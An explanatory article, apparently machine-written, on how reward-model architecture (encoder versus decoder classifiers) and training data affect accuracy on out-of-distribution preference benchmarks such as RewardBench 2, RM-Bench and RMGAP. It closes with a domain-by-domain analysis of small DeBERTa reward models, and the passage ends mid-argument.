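# How reward-model architecture and training data affect accuracy on preference benchmarks outside the training distribution

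## How encoder and decoder reward models turn text into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that people (or automatic judges standing in for them) would prefer. Developers use this number to estimate quality when they cannot ask a person every time. Most reward models start from a transformer already trained on a large body of text, usually an encoder or a decoder. Encoders, such as BERT and DeBERTa, usually learn by filling in masked words, and each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw on every other token. Decoders, such as Llama and Qwen, learn by predicting the next token, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

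Small encoder reward models often do well on held-out examples from their own training data but score close to chance on examples from other sources. Reward models built from decoders lose much less accuracy. The encoder design may not explain this gap, because the two groups differ in much more than the direction of attention. Separating the possible causes requires knowing what each kind of model computes.

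### What the scores are for

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning. The language model under training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists several other uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score, without any change to the model's weights. In rejection sampling, developers select high-scoring answers in the same way, then fine-tune the language model on them. Developers also use scores to filter training data.

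Reward models learn from preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the rejected answer says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The marks can come from a person, another language model acting as judge, or a check against a known correct answer.

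A preference pair records which of two answers is better, but not how good either one is. Training therefore has to produce a numerical score for each answer from these comparisons alone.

### From pairs to numbers

The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item $i$ has a hidden positive strength $p_i$, and that a judge comparing two items picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. A neural network naturally outputs numbers of either sign, so practitioners write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ and let the network produce $r_i$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

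$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The difference $r_i - r_j$ is the margin. A margin of zero means a coin flip.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, works through the derivation, which ends in the Bradley–Terry loss for a single pair:

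$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

This is logistic regression with the margin as its input. The loss is 0.693 at a margin of zero, shrinks towards zero as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's, and grows roughly in proportion to the size of the margin when the model scores the rejected answer higher. Each pair's gradient is scaled by $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing, and pairs it gets badly wrong contribute the most.

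For example, EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a small encoder, can be used to score two answers to the question of what causes the seasons. Answer A cites the tilt of the Earth's axis. Answer B gives the popular but wrong explanation that the Earth moves closer to the Sun in summer. The model scores A at -1.0902 and B at -2.3133, a margin of 1.2231 in favour of A.

Applying the sigmoid directly to that margin gives 77%. EvalForge first divides the margin by a constant called a temperature, here 1.1668, fitted on held-out pairs so that the predicted probabilities match how often the model is right. That gives 1.2231 / 1.1668 = 1.0482, and the sigmoid of 1.0482 is 0.740, a predicted 74% chance that a judge prefers A. The temperature affects the model's confidence but not which answer wins, because dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the margin's sign.

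Both scores are negative, even though A is a good answer. This is fine, because the zero point means nothing. Add 5 to both and they become 3.9098 and 2.6867, with the same margin of 1.2231, the same probability and the same loss. In general

$$(r_i + c) - (r_j + c) = r_i - r_j$$

for any constant $c$, and since the loss contains only the difference, no amount of training data can pin $c$ down.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any preference probability, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. A model could add 100 to the score of every answer about cooking and nothing to the scores of answers about law, and the loss would be identical. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the same limit in terms of the data, where scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training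 comparisons. If labellers only compare poems with poems, their choices give no basis for ranking a poem against a piece of code.

One version of rejection sampling in Lambert's lecture pools the answers to all prompts and keeps those with the highest scores overall. Lambert warns that this can favour easy prompts. It also relies on comparing scores across prompts, which the training loss does not constrain. Picking the best answer to each prompt separately avoids both problems.

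### An encoder, step by step

Take the seasons example again and follow answer A through DeBERTa.

The software first splits the text into tokens and arranges them in one sequence: a special classifier token, the prompt, a separator token, the answer, and another separator. Some encoders also add a learned marker to each token to show whether it belongs to the prompt or the answer. In Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v2* documentation, the number of such markers defaults to zero, so only the separator distinguishes the two. When EvalForge prepared its model for an outside benchmark, the stock input format dropped the separator and merged word pieces across the boundary, so EvalForge had to register a custom format that matched the training layout token for token. The model also has a limit of 512 tokens, and the software cuts off the end of an answer that exceeds it.

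Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base-size model, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a set of weights for each token over the tokens in the sequence, and uses them to mix information from those tokens into the token's own vector. An encoder can give weight to tokens anywhere in the sequence, so at every layer the vector for "seasons" in the prompt can take in information from "tilted" in the answer, and vice versa.

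The last layer produces one vector per token, but the model needs a single vector for the whole text. Getting from many vectors to one is called pooling. Microsoft's *Source code for DeBERTa.deberta.pooling* (2019) takes the final vector of the first token, the classifier token, and ignores the rest. During training, it randomly zeroes some of the vector's entries (dropout, a guard against overfitting). It then multiplies the vector by a square matrix of learned weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The classifier token has no meaning of its own, but it can draw on the entire prompt and answer at every layer, so its vector can come to summarize them.

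Last, a linear layer with one output multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a learned weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and returns -1.0902. The bias implements the arbitrary constant described earlier. Because it adds the same amount to every score, it cancels out of every margin and receives no training signal from the loss.

Answer B goes through the same network in a separate pass. Neither answer has any influence on the other's score.

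### A decoder-based classifier, step by step

A decoder built for chat takes its input in a specific format. Developers store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and its content. A small program called a chat template turns the list into one string, with special markers showing whose turn it is and where it ends. The prompt goes in as the user's message and the answer as the assistant's. Templates vary between model families, and Lambert warns that a small mismatch between template and tokenizer can break training.

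The vectors then pass through layers of the same general type as before, except that attention is causal, meaning token $t$ can put weight only on tokens 1 to $t$. The usual implementation adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later token before converting scores into weights, so those weights are exactly zero. In a reward model, the prompt comes before the answer, so the vectors for the prompt's tokens are the same whichever answer follows, and only the answer's tokens can relate the two. One cannot tell from the architecture alone whether this lowers accuracy.

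In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself and so can't summarize the text. Only the last token can attend to all the others, so the model computes the score from that token's final vector. Software processes texts in batches and pads the short ones to equal length, so in Lambert's sample code the model counts the real tokens in each text to find the last one. Otherwise it would score a padding token.

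An ordinary decoder would feed that vector to its word-prediction layer, which outputs a value for every token in the vocabulary. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers make a reward model by replacing this layer with a linear layer that has one output. Because the new layer is tiny, nearly all of the resulting decoder-based classifier starts out the same as the base model, including whatever the base model learned about facts, arithmetic or following instructions.

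Skywork, which publishes reward models of this type, shows two of them scoring the same pair of answers. The model with 27 billion parameters returns 0.5625 and -8.5, and the one with 8 billion returns 13.6875 and -9.1875. Both score the first answer higher, by margins of 9.06 and 22.88. The smaller model's margin is more than twice as large, but neither the scores nor the margins can be compared directly between the two models, because reward models don't share a zero point or a unit size.

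The DeBERTa model and a Skywork model use the same basic loss function and final step, and both score one answer per pass. They differ in the attention rule, the token that supplies the summary, the input format, the pretraining task, the number of parameters (184 million for DeBERTa, billions for Skywork) and the preference pairs used for training. Any of these differences could contribute to a gap in accuracy between the two models.

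### One answer at a time, two together, or a verdict in words

The methods described so far score each answer separately. This takes little compute, since four answers need only four passes. It also always produces a consistent ranking, because if answer A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C.

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, argue that scoring each answer separately can miss differences between answers from good language models. Those differences may be slight, and even people find it hard to grade an answer without another to compare it with. PairRanker, the paper's alternative (released as PairRM), reads the prompt and both answers in one sequence, with a marker token before each of the three parts. Attention can then link a phrase in one answer to the corresponding phrase in the other. The model joins the prompt marker's final vector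 to each answer marker's final vector, and a small network turns each combination into a score. The difference between the two scores is the model's confidence that the first answer is better.

Each of those scores depends on both answers in the pair, so an answer's score can change when the other answer changes. It can also change if the two answers swap places, because the model encodes position. Jiang and colleagues shuffle the order during training to encourage consistent scores. Ranking also takes more computation. Comparing four answers in both orders takes 12 passes, though a procedure that carries the current winner forward finds a single best answer in three rounds of comparison.

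A model that takes in both answers can also represent preferences that individual scores cannot. Suppose labellers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, each of those preferences corresponds to a score margin of 1, so the margin of A over C has to be 2, which corresponds to 88%. If labellers choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of individual scores fits all three numbers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that individual scores can reproduce the preferences if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

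When the condition fails, training still produces scores, but they are a compromise that depends on which pairs appeared most often in the training data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore predicts that pairwise models will depend less on the training distribution than models that score answers alone. This argument applies most clearly to an ideal model with unlimited data. The paper concedes that with a finite dataset, a pairwise model will also be less accurate on kinds of answers that were rare in training, and small encoders trained on limited data are far from that ideal.

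The third format has no score layer at all. A language model keeps its word-prediction layer and writes its judgment as text. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt for this, which asks the model to compare two answers, explain itself briefly, disregard their order and length, and finish with a fixed code for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Malik and colleagues use two variants, one in which the judge picks the best of four answers and one in which it rates a single answer. (The "temperature" in discussions of such judges is a different quantity from EvalForge's. It controls how random the wording is, and Lambert notes that people often set it to zero to make the verdicts more stable.)

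Scoring format and architecture are separate choices. Jiang and colleagues built PairRanker on an encoder, so comparing PairRM with a Llama classifier that scores each answer separately changes both the format and the architecture. We can therefore infer little about the effect of attention direction from any gap between the two models.

### Two ways for test data to differ from training data

Test data is in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training data. EvalForge trained its model on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs labelled by a language model. A held-out part of UltraFeedback is in-distribution for that model because it has the same labeller, mix of prompts and conventions about what a good answer looks like. Test data is out-of-distribution when its prompts, answers or labelling rule differ from those of the training data. This difference is called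 distribution shift, and it helps to split it in two.

In the first kind of distribution shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule stays the same. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) provides a clean example by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, both judged by the same labellers. It also keeps a dataset's prompts but has different language models write new answers, which GPT-4 labels under the dataset's original protocol. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers as separate problems.

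In the second kind, the same inputs get different labels. One prompt in *RewardBench 2* asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. Malik and colleagues mark a refusal as chosen and three sets of instructions as rejected. If the labellers of a training set preferred whichever answer did most to fulfil the request, they would rank the refusal last, and a reward model that learned their rule perfectly would get this prompt wrong.

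Shifts in the inputs and shifts in the labelling rule call for different remedies. When the inputs shift, the training rule still determines the right answer, and a better model, with more knowledge or broader pretraining, may find it. When the rule shifts, more skill at applying the old rule does not help. If the two rules agree on 60% of the test pairs, a model that has mastered the training rule scores 60%, and if they agree on half or fewer, it scores at or below chance. The loss does not prevent this, because minimizing it fits whatever regularity the labels contain. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that Bradley–Terry scores can fit labellers' systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers, which the model will then apply to data where nobody shares that preference.

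Real test sets often differ from the training data in both the text and the labeller's preferences. EvalForge also tested its model on one person's blind votes between answers from two language models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The prompts and answers were new, and the labeller was a human instead of an AI. A drop in accuracy on such a test could come from the unfamiliar text or from the person's different preferences, and the accuracy figure alone cannot separate these causes.

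## How the benchmarks are built and what their scores mean

A reward-model benchmark consists of prompts, answers, and a rule for deciding which answer is better. Changing any of these can move the same model's score by tens of points. The score also depends on the number of answers per prompt, because picking the best of four is harder than picking the better of two.

### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models, in 2024. It has 2,985 preference pairs in four sections, and random guessing scores 50%.

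The Chat section (358 pairs) sets good answers to open-ended requests against poor ones. Chat Hard (456 pairs) comes mostly from LLMBar, an earlier test set designed to fool language-model judges. Many of its rejected answers read well but respond to a slightly different instruction. Safety (740 pairs) includes dangerous requests, where the chosen answer is a refusal, and harmless requests with alarming words, where the refusal is rejected. Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions to math problems against a language model's wrong ones. An early version of the overall score also included a fifth section of older test sets at half weight, so overall scores from different dates are not always comparable.

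Scores on RewardBench's Chat category neared the maximum almost at once. Many of its pairs set a strong language model against a weak one, such as GPT-4 Turbo against the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, and a reward model can judge these correctly by picking the more polished response. In an early table of the 20 best open models, 12 already scored above 95% on Chat, while the best score on Chat Hard was 76.8%. Later models closed much of the remaining gap. In 2025, Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on their replacement benchmark than on RewardBench. They also saw signs that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench, whose prompts come largely from published test sets.

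### RewardBench 2

The replacement has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people typed to a chatbot, so they were new to every reward model that existed at the time. Malik and colleagues also checked the prompts against 20 widely used language-model tests and found no overlap. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. The reward model scores all four and passes if the correct answer gets the highest score, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

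| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct | How the makers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tests the constraint |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right result | Majority vote of model answers, then a check by hand |
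| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a rubric requires | GPT-4o applies the rubric, then people check |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt as written, not an altered version | The makers checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally valid answers | By hand |

The source of the wrong answers affects how hard they are to detect. In Factuality, some wrong answers come from language models told to insert subtle errors, and others contain mistakes the models made without being told to. Reward models were less accurate on the second kind. In the instruction-following domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model. Otherwise, an answer that missed the constraint might be so much better in other ways that it deserved to win, which would make the label doubtful.

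Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model's family. A benchmark with answers from only one family would therefore favour reward models built on that family. RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 language models.

One prompt in Ties asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The score combines two tests. Every right answer has to outscore every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one has to exceed the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Suppose a model gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and brown 2.0. It passes both tests. If it gives green 2.4 instead, it still passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap between red and green (2.6) is larger than the gap between green and brown (0.4).

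The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 prompts in Ties count for as much as the 495 in Focus. Including Ties in the average also lowers the chance level. On a prompt with seven right answers and three wrong ones, a random ordering puts all seven right answers above the three wrong ones once in 120 tries. A guesser who got 25% on the other five domains and almost nothing on Ties would average about 21%.

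### RM-Bench, PPE, RMB and JudgeBench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates content from style. For most of its 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer. Each answer has a short version, a long version, and a long version with Markdown formatting, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy is measured on the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style, "easy" accuracy on the three in which the correct answer has the richer style, and "hard" accuracy on the three in which the incorrect answer does. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect sentence. The best model overall in 2024 scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones. The hard comparisons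 are out-of-distribution by design for any reward model whose training data mostly favoured long, formatted answers, even when the topics are familiar.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. The first consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. The second has 2,555 prompts from five public tests with checkable answers, with 32 answers to each prompt. The votes are noisy, and even the best entry, an ensemble of strong language-model judges, agreed with only 68.6% of them, so a reward model that scores 62% is only 6.6 points below the best result. The votes are out-of-distribution for a reward model trained on an AI's labels, such as EvalForge's DeBERTa, but much less so for one trained on earlier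 Arena votes.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 everyday scenarios, with prompts mainly from real conversations and answers from 14 language models. GPT-4 rated each answer on a five-point scale. The benchmark has over 18,000 pairs, plus lists in which the reward model must score one winner above every loser; *RM-R1* (2025) gives the total as 25,845 items. On a sample, people agreed with GPT-4's choice in 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs, so a score well above that range may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people. RMB's prompts, answers and labelling rule all differ from the training data of a reward model trained on human votes, but for one trained on UltraFeedback, which also has AI labels, the labelling rule differs less than the prompts and answers do.

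Tan and colleagues released JudgeBench in 2024 to test language models that act as judges, but it can also test reward models. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer from the same language model to a question in general knowledge, reasoning, math or coding. The benchmark is out-of-distribution for reward models trained mainly on preferences from open-ended chat, where the label seldom depends on whether an answer is verifiably correct.

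### The better of two and the best of four

A score of 45% sounds worse than one of 60%, but on a best-of-4 benchmark it is the stronger result. A simple model makes the two comparable. Suppose that a reward model's scores for wrong answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that its scores for correct answers follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$, and that all scores are independent. The difference between one correct and one wrong score then has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

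$$P_{\text{pairwise}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. To win out of four, a correct answer with score $x$ has to beat three wrong ones, each with probability $\Phi(x)$. Averaging over the possible values of $x$ gives

$$P_{\text{best-of-4}} = \int \phi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^3\,dx,$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. A pairwise accuracy of 60% means $d = 0.36$, which gives a best-of-4 accuracy of about 35%. The same calculation turns 70% into about 47%, 80% into 61% and 90% into 78%.

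Cubing the pairwise accuracy gives the wrong result. It turns 50% into 12.5%, but random guessing gets 25%. The three comparisons aren't independent because they share a correct answer, and if that answer scores high enough to beat one wrong answer, it will probably beat the others.

Real scores are not exactly normal, but the conversion is still fairly accurate. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy for the same reward models on the same answers. One model scored 62.7% pairwise and 39.3% best-of-4, where the formula predicts 38.0%. Another scored 70.0% and 49.2%, where the formula predicts 46.9%. The formula only accounts for the difference in format, so it can't predict a model's score on RewardBench 2 from its score on RMB, because the prompts and answers also differ.

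Accuracy can also depend on how a benchmark scores ties. A judge that rates answers from 1 to 10 often gives several the same rating. Malik and colleagues award partial credit for ties, such as half a point for a two-way tie. Zhou and Li count a win only when the correct answer scores strictly higher. On their benchmark, one small language model that rated answers individually got 43.8% pairwise and 20.0% best-of-4. Both figures are below chance, but they may reflect frequent ties rather than a preference for wrong answers.

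### How much of a difference is noise

With $n$ prompts and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error of a measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the 160 instruction-following prompts in RewardBench 2, at chance, that is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{160}} \approx 0.034,$$

or 3.4 points. A guesser would land between about 18% and 32% in 19 out of 20 such tests. A small encoder that scores 29% on this domain may therefore have learned nothing about following instructions, and a gap between 40% and 44% comes down to six or seven prompts. The error for Focus, the largest domain, is 1.9 points at chance, and the error of the overall average is roughly one point. RewardBench has one subset of only 28 pairs, where the standard error at chance is 9.4 points.

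Besides sampling error, benchmark results vary because the software does not always return the same score for the same text. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that got 42.9% on a held-out part of UltraFeedback when the software scored one text at a time, 47.6% with two, and 48.0% with three, with no other changes. One problem was truncation, which could cut off the final token, which a decoder-based classifier uses to compute its score. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic also contributed.

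DeBERTa had a more serious fault. Interconnects gave a DeBERTa model a batch of five identical texts and got scores of -1.98, -2.71, -2.59, -2.74 and -2.57, while a decoder in the same test scored all five at -1.1133. The largest gap between the DeBERTa scores is 0.77, which under the Bradley–Terry model means a 68% preference for one text over an identical copy. The widely used Hugging Face library did not properly support batches for this architecture and gave no warning. Any DeBERTa result from batched scoring with that software could therefore be wrong for reasons unrelated to what the model learned, and random errors of this kind would usually pull accuracy towards chance.

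Interconnects reports that, after fixes to truncation and padding, the scores of three models each changed by about one point as the batch size varied. The models' average margins between chosen and rejected answers were 2.6, 0.8 and -0.2, so these results barely support its suggestion that models with wider margins should suffer less from such noise. Interconnects calls an error of 1% to 3% unavoidable for most results, which is as large as many of the gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

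### What the scores predict

Developers mostly care about accuracy because they expect a more accurate reward model to lead to better answers. This is largely true for best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, in areas such as math, coding and factual recall. They then graded the answers that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87. That figure depends on the setup. The reward models ranged from very weak to very strong, which raises any correlation, and the researchers deliberately used a mediocre language model. When they tried stronger ones, too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice between them to matter much.

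Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with 17 reward models. The policy (the language model being trained) always started as the same 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tulu 3 family, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO.

Nine of the reward models came from the same family as the policy and had trained on preference data with matching prompts. Their scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The lowest-scoring reward model of the nine produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one. Three others, trained on data with deliberately flipped labels, scored from 6.1 to 42.0 and produced worse policies, so a very low score is still a reason to expect a worse policy.

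Three more reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is related to Tulu 3 but had different later training. They had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, between 69.4 and 72.9, and performed best in best-of-N sampling. But the policies trained on them with PPO scored only 54.5 to 56.4. The last two reward models came from the policy's own family but were trained on preference data with different prompts. Their policies scored 57.0 and 58.5.

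Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and final policy performance is about 0.72, but it falls to about 0.21 without the one run that had flipped labels. Every reward model in the experiment shared the policy's tokenizer, so none was an encoder like DeBERTa, and the results don't show how well one would work with PPO.

One plausible reason for the difference is that PPO can push the policy towards new kinds of answers that the reward model overrates, which best-of-N sampling cannot do. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of one language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers that the reward model has ranked beforehand. They then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting models. Accuracy on their human-preference data correlated with the votes at 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave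 more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, which is consistent with this explanation because it suggests that training can exploit a weakness in a single area. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, but with only nine reward models, all of them strong, a few changes in rank could greatly change the correlation.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and PPO results, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. They used four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

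### Tests that look for disagreement or change the preference

Two tests from 2026 move away from measuring which answer is better in general. *UXBench Pro* (2026) summarizes the criticism behind such work, which is that RewardBench 2 fixed leaked prompts and near-ceiling scores but still relies on curated preference data and mainly measures correctness.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes PMDC, a method for finding cases on which reward models disagree. It starts with 1,000 prompts, rewritten to reduce the risk of data leakage, and five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models score every answer, and the method rescales each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models, it selects the ten pairs of answers on which their margins, the differences between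 the two answers' rescaled scores, are furthest apart. The 45 pairs of reward models give 450 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judges which answer is better, and it agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a 200-case sample.

The resulting order looks very different from RewardBench 2's. A Skywork model that ranks first in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of cases, while an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model came first with 91.6%. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, the only small encoder of the ten, came eighth with 36.7%.

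These percentages measure how often each model was right in its most extreme disagreements with the other nine, so they can differ greatly from its ordinary accuracy. One model must be wrong in each disagreement, so the ten figures average close to 50% (49.9%). A model at 24.9% was usually wrong in these disagreements but could still be right about the great majority of ordinary pairs. Each figure is based on only 90 cases and has a standard error of about five points, although five repeat runs with fresh prompts ranked the models in nearly the same order. The rescaling is a bigger concern, because one extreme score stretches a model's range and shrinks all its other margins, which affects the cases that the method selects. A model's rank may therefore depend partly on the shape of its score distribution.

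RMGAP, from Zhou and Li, keeps the answers fixed and changes what the user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers to the same request in different styles, for example a terse, formal definition of armed robbery and a chatty, detailed one. Language models then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each answer is correct for one of the four prompts and wrong for the other three, so a reward model that always favours the same style or ignores the prompt scores exactly at chance, which is 50% pairwise and 25% best-of-4. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per item.

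Zhou and Li tested 24 setups, all with at least 7 billion parameters, so RMGAP has no results yet for small encoders. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, from a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. The highest best-of-4 accuracy was 49.27%, from a language model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all four answers at once, though the Skywork model came within 0.11 points of it. The Skywork model was far more stable, ranking the four answers identically across all three phrasings of a request 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the larger model. Language models wrote all the answers and the tailored prompts, and the answers differ only in style. RMGAP therefore mostly measures whether a reward model can follow a stated style preference, though real users often leave such preferences unstated.

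## What small encoder reward models score outside their training data

Most of these benchmarks include few or no small encoders, so the evidence comes from a handful of models. OpenAssistant and EvalForge each trained a DeBERTa model that scores one answer at a time, while PairRM takes two answers together as input. All three do poorly overall on data unlike their training data, but each does well in some domains and worse than chance in others, which an average can hide. TinyRM, a newer family, scores much higher, but under conditions that favour it.

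### Two DeBERTa models

EvalForge fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 184 million parameters, for one pass over 60,700 UltraFeedback pairs, which took about 1.7 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Another run, with a learning rate 2.5 times as high, failed to learn and scored 51.0% on held-out pairs, where chance is 50%. All the results below come from the one successful run, so they don't show how much scores vary between random seeds.

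OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) is larger, with 435 million parameters, and was not trained on UltraFeedback. Its training data combines human comparisons of summaries, human comparisons of answers researched on the web (WebGPT), Anthropic's dialogue data on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH-RLHF), and a synthetic set of instructions and answers. The two models share an architecture and score answers in the same way, but differ in size and in the prompts, answers and labellers used for their training data.

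On 1,987 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, EvalForge's model gets 70.3% right and OpenAssistant's larger model gets 60.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the gap is much too large to be chance. On RewardBench 2, EvalForge's model scores 25.3 and OpenAssistant's scores 32.0, which suggests that the smaller model's lead on UltraFeedback depended on the pairs resembling its training data.

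A score of 70.3% is modest even on familiar data, and a high score there can be misleading. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-base* lists validation scores for the large DeBERTa, one of the group's earlier encoders, of 61.1% on WebGPT, 72.2% on summaries and 99.9% on the synthetic set. OpenAssistant suspects that the synthetic pairs contain a surface pattern that makes the chosen answer trivial to spot. A model can learn such a pattern and score almost perfectly on held-out pairs from the same set without learning anything that helps on other data.

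EvalForge also compared its model with 15 blind votes by one person. The model agreed with six (40%), which EvalForge describes as a drop to chance. Fifteen votes are too few to show whether agreement fell to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 68%, and a model that agreed with this person 60% of the time would still match six or fewer votes in about one in ten such tests.

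### The average of 25.3 is not the random floor

EvalForge ran its model on RewardBench 2 on August 13, 2026. The scores by domain do not support its conclusion that the model is "at the random floor" out of distribution. The table compares these scores with the official leaderboard's scores for OpenAssistant's model and gives the standard error of a score from random guessing in each domain.

| Domain | Chance | Standard error at chance | 184M DeBERTa (EvalForge) | 435M DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) |
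|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 25 | 2.0 | 28.8 | 38.5 |
| Focus | 25 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 27.7 |
| Math | 25 | 3.2 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Precise instruction following | 25 | 3.4 | 23.1 | 26.9 |
| Safety | 25 | 2.0 | 35.8 | 36.7 |
| Ties | near 0 | – | 1.4 | 12.0 |
| Average of all six | about 21 | about 1 | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Average without Ties | 25 | 1.2 | 30.1 | 36.0 |

The overall score of 25.3 is close to 25 by coincidence. EvalForge warns readers not to compare the Ties score with 25%, and the same warning applies to the overall score because it includes Ties. Random guessing would average about 21 overall. Without Ties, the smaller model averages 30.1, more than four standard errors above chance.

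That average combines very different results. The Math score is almost seven standard errors above chance, and the Safety score is more than five above. Factuality is 1.9 standard errors above chance, which is suggestive but could be luck. Precise instruction following is at chance, and Focus is nearly five standard errors below it.

The math score is the most surprising of these. By the conversion given earlier, 47.1% on a best-of-4 test corresponds to about 70% on pairs, the same as the model's accuracy on UltraFeedback itself. A network this small, trained for under two hours on general chat preferences, probably isn't checking the calculations. The four answers to a math prompt can come from any of eight language models, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o. Stronger models produce more of the correct answers, so a reward model that recognizes a strong model's writing style would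 beat chance without following the argument.

Results in the instruction-following domain give this explanation some support. In that domain, Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same language model, which removes the cue, and both DeBERTa models score at chance. The support is weak because this domain is hard for every reward model.

A similar cue may help with Safety. Most recent language models refuse the requests that they should refuse under the benchmark's rubrics, so Malik and colleagues had to collect many of the harmful answers from old, small or deliberately unsafe models, or from better models prompted to misbehave. A reward model could therefore favour some of the refusals because they are better written. Nobody has tested either explanation on these two encoders. A simple test would be to score both encoders on sets of answers that all come from one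 language model.

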